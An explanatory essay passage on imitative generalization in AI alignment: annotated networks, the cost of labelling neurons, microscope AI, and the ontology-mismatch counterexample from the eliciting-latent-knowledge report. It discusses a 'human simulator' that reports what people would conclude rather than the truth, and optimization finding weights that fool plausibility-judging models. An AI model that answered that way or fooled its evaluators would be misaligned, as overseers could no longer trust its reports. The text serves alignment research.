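If the labellers believe the annotations and report the network's probability for each breed, the sum is the ordinary training objective for a classifier, so developers can improve W with gradient descent. Barnes proposed starting from a network already trained on D, which would have many useful features. Finding good weights might then take little more computation than training the direct predictor. In the earlier example, judging 1,000 text documents took between 3 and 3,700 times as much computation, depending on how much of the work developers could reuse or skip.

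However, an instruction to copy a neural network is the kind of document that people are supposed to reject. An annotated network differs from the direct predictor only in that people can use the annotations to judge how it works. If the annotations are wrong, people are again trusting a predictor they don't understand.

The fit to D won't reveal a wrong annotation. Suppose part of the network detects snow, but the annotation labels it a husky detector. Since every husky in D stands on snow, the wrong label predicts the breeds just as well as a correct one would. Barnes relied on the plausibility score to catch the error. If people could see a snow detector setting off the husky output with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would find that implausible.

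Labellers can also test an annotation directly. If they run the network on a photo of an empty snowy field and the "husky detector" responds, the label is wrong, and they can see this without knowing anything about breeds. Similar tests would work for any part of the network that detects something people can recognise. These tests matter because a coat detector trained on D might fail on dogs in a different setting, and the method was meant to avoid relying on a network to generalize from D to D*. Labellers can check that the detector still finds coats in photos from D*, but they can't do the same for a part of a protein-folding network that detects something nobody has a name for.

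### The price of the labels

The search for weights may take little compute, but someone or something has to label the neurons, and a large network has millions of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling in three steps. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages. The explanation's score measured how closely those predictions matched the neuron's real activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

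They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, as did explanations that people wrote. GPT-4 was far weaker than current models, so a new attempt should do better, but part of the difficulty was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

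For that reason, researchers turned to combinations of neurons, called features, that each seemed to represent one idea. A network can have many times more features than neurons, and each needs its own label. Suppose a network has 5 million neurons, and explaining and testing one label takes 20,000 tokens. At the price of $2.50 per million tokens used earlier for GPT-5.4, a label costs five cents. If a person then checks every label for one minute, the totals are:

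| What needs a label | Labels | Computation | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron | 5 million | $250,000 | 42 working years |
| Each neuron's positive and negative activity separately | 10 million | $500,000 | 83 working years |
| 20 features per neuron | 100 million | $5 million | 830 working years |

The row that applies depends on how many jobs each neuron has. If 90 percent of the 5 million neurons had one main job for positive activity and one for negative activity, 10 million labels would cover the main jobs of those neurons, and the other 500,000 would need longer descriptions.

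Neurons with several meanings are less of a problem for conditional predictions than for plausibility scores. To make a prediction about one photo, a labeller may need only the meaning that each active neuron has in that photo, whereas a plausibility score has to account for all of a neuron's meanings.

The labels also have to be accurate. An error rate of 1 percent would make 100,000 of the 10 million labels wrong, and one mislabelled snow detector could be enough to misclassify the huskies in D*. High average scores are not very reassuring, because automatic measures of how easy features are to explain often fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

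People also need to know how the parts work together. Suppose each of the 5 million neurons depends strongly on 20 others. Checking whether those 100 million connections make sense would take about 140 working years at ten seconds each, and some problems would show up only in longer chains of connections. Models trained on people's judgments could do most of this checking, as they would for text. Because these models are neural networks, developers could use their gradients to make W look more plausible, but this would also be an efficient way to find weights that fool the models.

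### From an enormous text to the predictor's own structure

Christiano first imagined a Z much larger than any neural network, with a second model producing parts of it on request. Christiano had largely given up this idea about a year later, in a comment quoted in *notes on learning the prior*. Z would have to "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network" (the direct predictor) instead of being a separate model that writes out what the predictor knows.

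Obfuscated arguments were part of the reason. If Z is an enormous text, people depend on debate or amplification to work out what it implies, so an argument whose flaw nobody can find is a problem for Z too. The reader discussing this with Christiano wasn't sure that a large Z created any difficulty beyond this reliance on debate. The other consideration was competitiveness, because a Z that has to match the direct predictor's accuracy would probably have to look much like the predictor's weights. Christiano's main reservation was that finding a version people can reason with "seems really hard" and might only restate the original problem.

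Irving reached a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior*, calling it "a likely endpoint" that Z would consist of weights. Irving also suggested that Z might contain a "homomorphic image" of the direct predictor, meaning a simpler copy that preserves some of its structure. People could then judge the copy, provided the parts it left out didn't affect the answers they cared about.

This makes the method similar to an older proposal called microscope AI, in which developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network to make decisions. They avoid deploying anything that resembles an agent, and can inspect each piece of knowledge before using it. Barnes pointed to OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the neurons in several image networks respond to. The team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, but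 it was unclear whether such tools could give people everything a network has learned.

Microscope AI trains the network once and explains it afterwards, so it needs no search over different versions of Z. But if nobody can explain how that network works, developers have no other network to choose. Imitative generalization requires a search, in which the plausibility score can favour a network that is easier to explain. *notes on learning the prior* asks whether the two proposals would become the same if Z had to resemble the predictor's weights. They would be nearly the same if only one set of weights predicted well enough, because the search would have only one option.

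### Reasons to keep some text

Annotations depend on a particular network. Neuron 327 may detect ears in one network and something else in another, so developers who train a new predictor have to pay for new labels. Text is easier to reuse. The instructions that Agrawal and colleagues optimized for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 points for instructions optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini. A text about huskies would also remain useful to people whichever model they used.

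Biddulph and Carroll recommend combining text and weights. In one experiment, they trained a model with reinforcement learning and then showed its answers to the text optimizer. This raised the final reward in the word-chain task by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had no clear effect in the other two tasks, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Developers looking for Z could similarly train the direct predictor first, use its answers to help write the text, and keep an annotated network for whatever the text fails to capture.

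In the dog example, the text could state that a husky has a thick coat, pointed ears and a curled tail, and that the background is irrelevant. The network would supply detectors for the coat, ears and tail. People would judge whether the sentence was plausible and test the three detectors, instead of labelling every neuron. This works only if those detectors are all the network needs to contribute. If the network's accuracy depends on thousands of faint patterns that nobody can describe, developers must either include them and pay people to label them, or leave them out and accept worse predictions.

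### A document without a word for "diamond"

The easiest Z to search for may be useless for the questions people want to ask. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues found a case in which imitative generalization would fail even if its technical difficulties were solved and it could find the best Z with as much computation as the unaligned benchmark needs for training.

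Christiano and colleagues described knowledge as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have variables for the diamond in the vault, the robber and the camera. Imitative generalization searches for changes to this net that help people predict what the camera will show. Ideally, the changes would add something new, such as a better account of how transistors behave, and leave the familiar objects in place. But the net that predicts best might contain no variable for a diamond at all. People could use that net to predict the video very accurately without knowing how to answer "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues called this an ontology mismatch.

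Some mismatches would be easy to deal with. If the new net recorded what was at every position in space, people could find the diamond by checking which positions contained it. Others might involve concepts that people lack. For example, an AI might predict long-term events from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's concepts as concepts at all. They noted that large language models contain some structures that people can identify and many that people can't.

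The plausibility score gives only limited protection against a Z with no familiar objects. People would probably give such a Z a low score, but a large D could outweigh it. If D contains a billion observations and the unfamiliar Z predicts each one better by an average of 0.001 nats, its total advantage is a million nats. The familiar version would be chosen only if people scored it as more plausible by at least that much. Developers could refuse to consider any Z without a diamond, but they might lose accuracy compared with the direct predictor.

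Adding questions about the diamond to D would not be enough, because people can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened. A Z could fit all those answers by predicting what a person would conclude from the video. If the camera later showed a false picture of a diamond, the same rule would give the answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues called a model that answers this way a human simulator, and imitative generalization was supposed to prevent this kind of answer.

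An annotated network has the same weakness. The annotations might correctly describe variables that predict the video without describing the diamond. Or the diamond's presence might depend on a relationship between parts of the network. In one of the report's examples, people would have to test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. Even if each variable had an accurate label, people would still need to discover that comparing them answers their question.

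This is a counterexample, and Christiano and colleagues didn't think it very likely that an AI would actually use a completely different account of physics. They hoped that people could eventually recognise the right translation by studying the net directly. They couldn't say whether the mismatch made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining problem of getting models to report what they know.

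The translation could also take more work than the evaluation it replaced. Christiano and colleagues considered a net with 10 trillion variables, in which answering almost any question might require looking at many of them. If a question about the diamond depended on one variable in a million, a person would have to inspect 10 million variables. At ten seconds each, a single answer would take about 14 working years.
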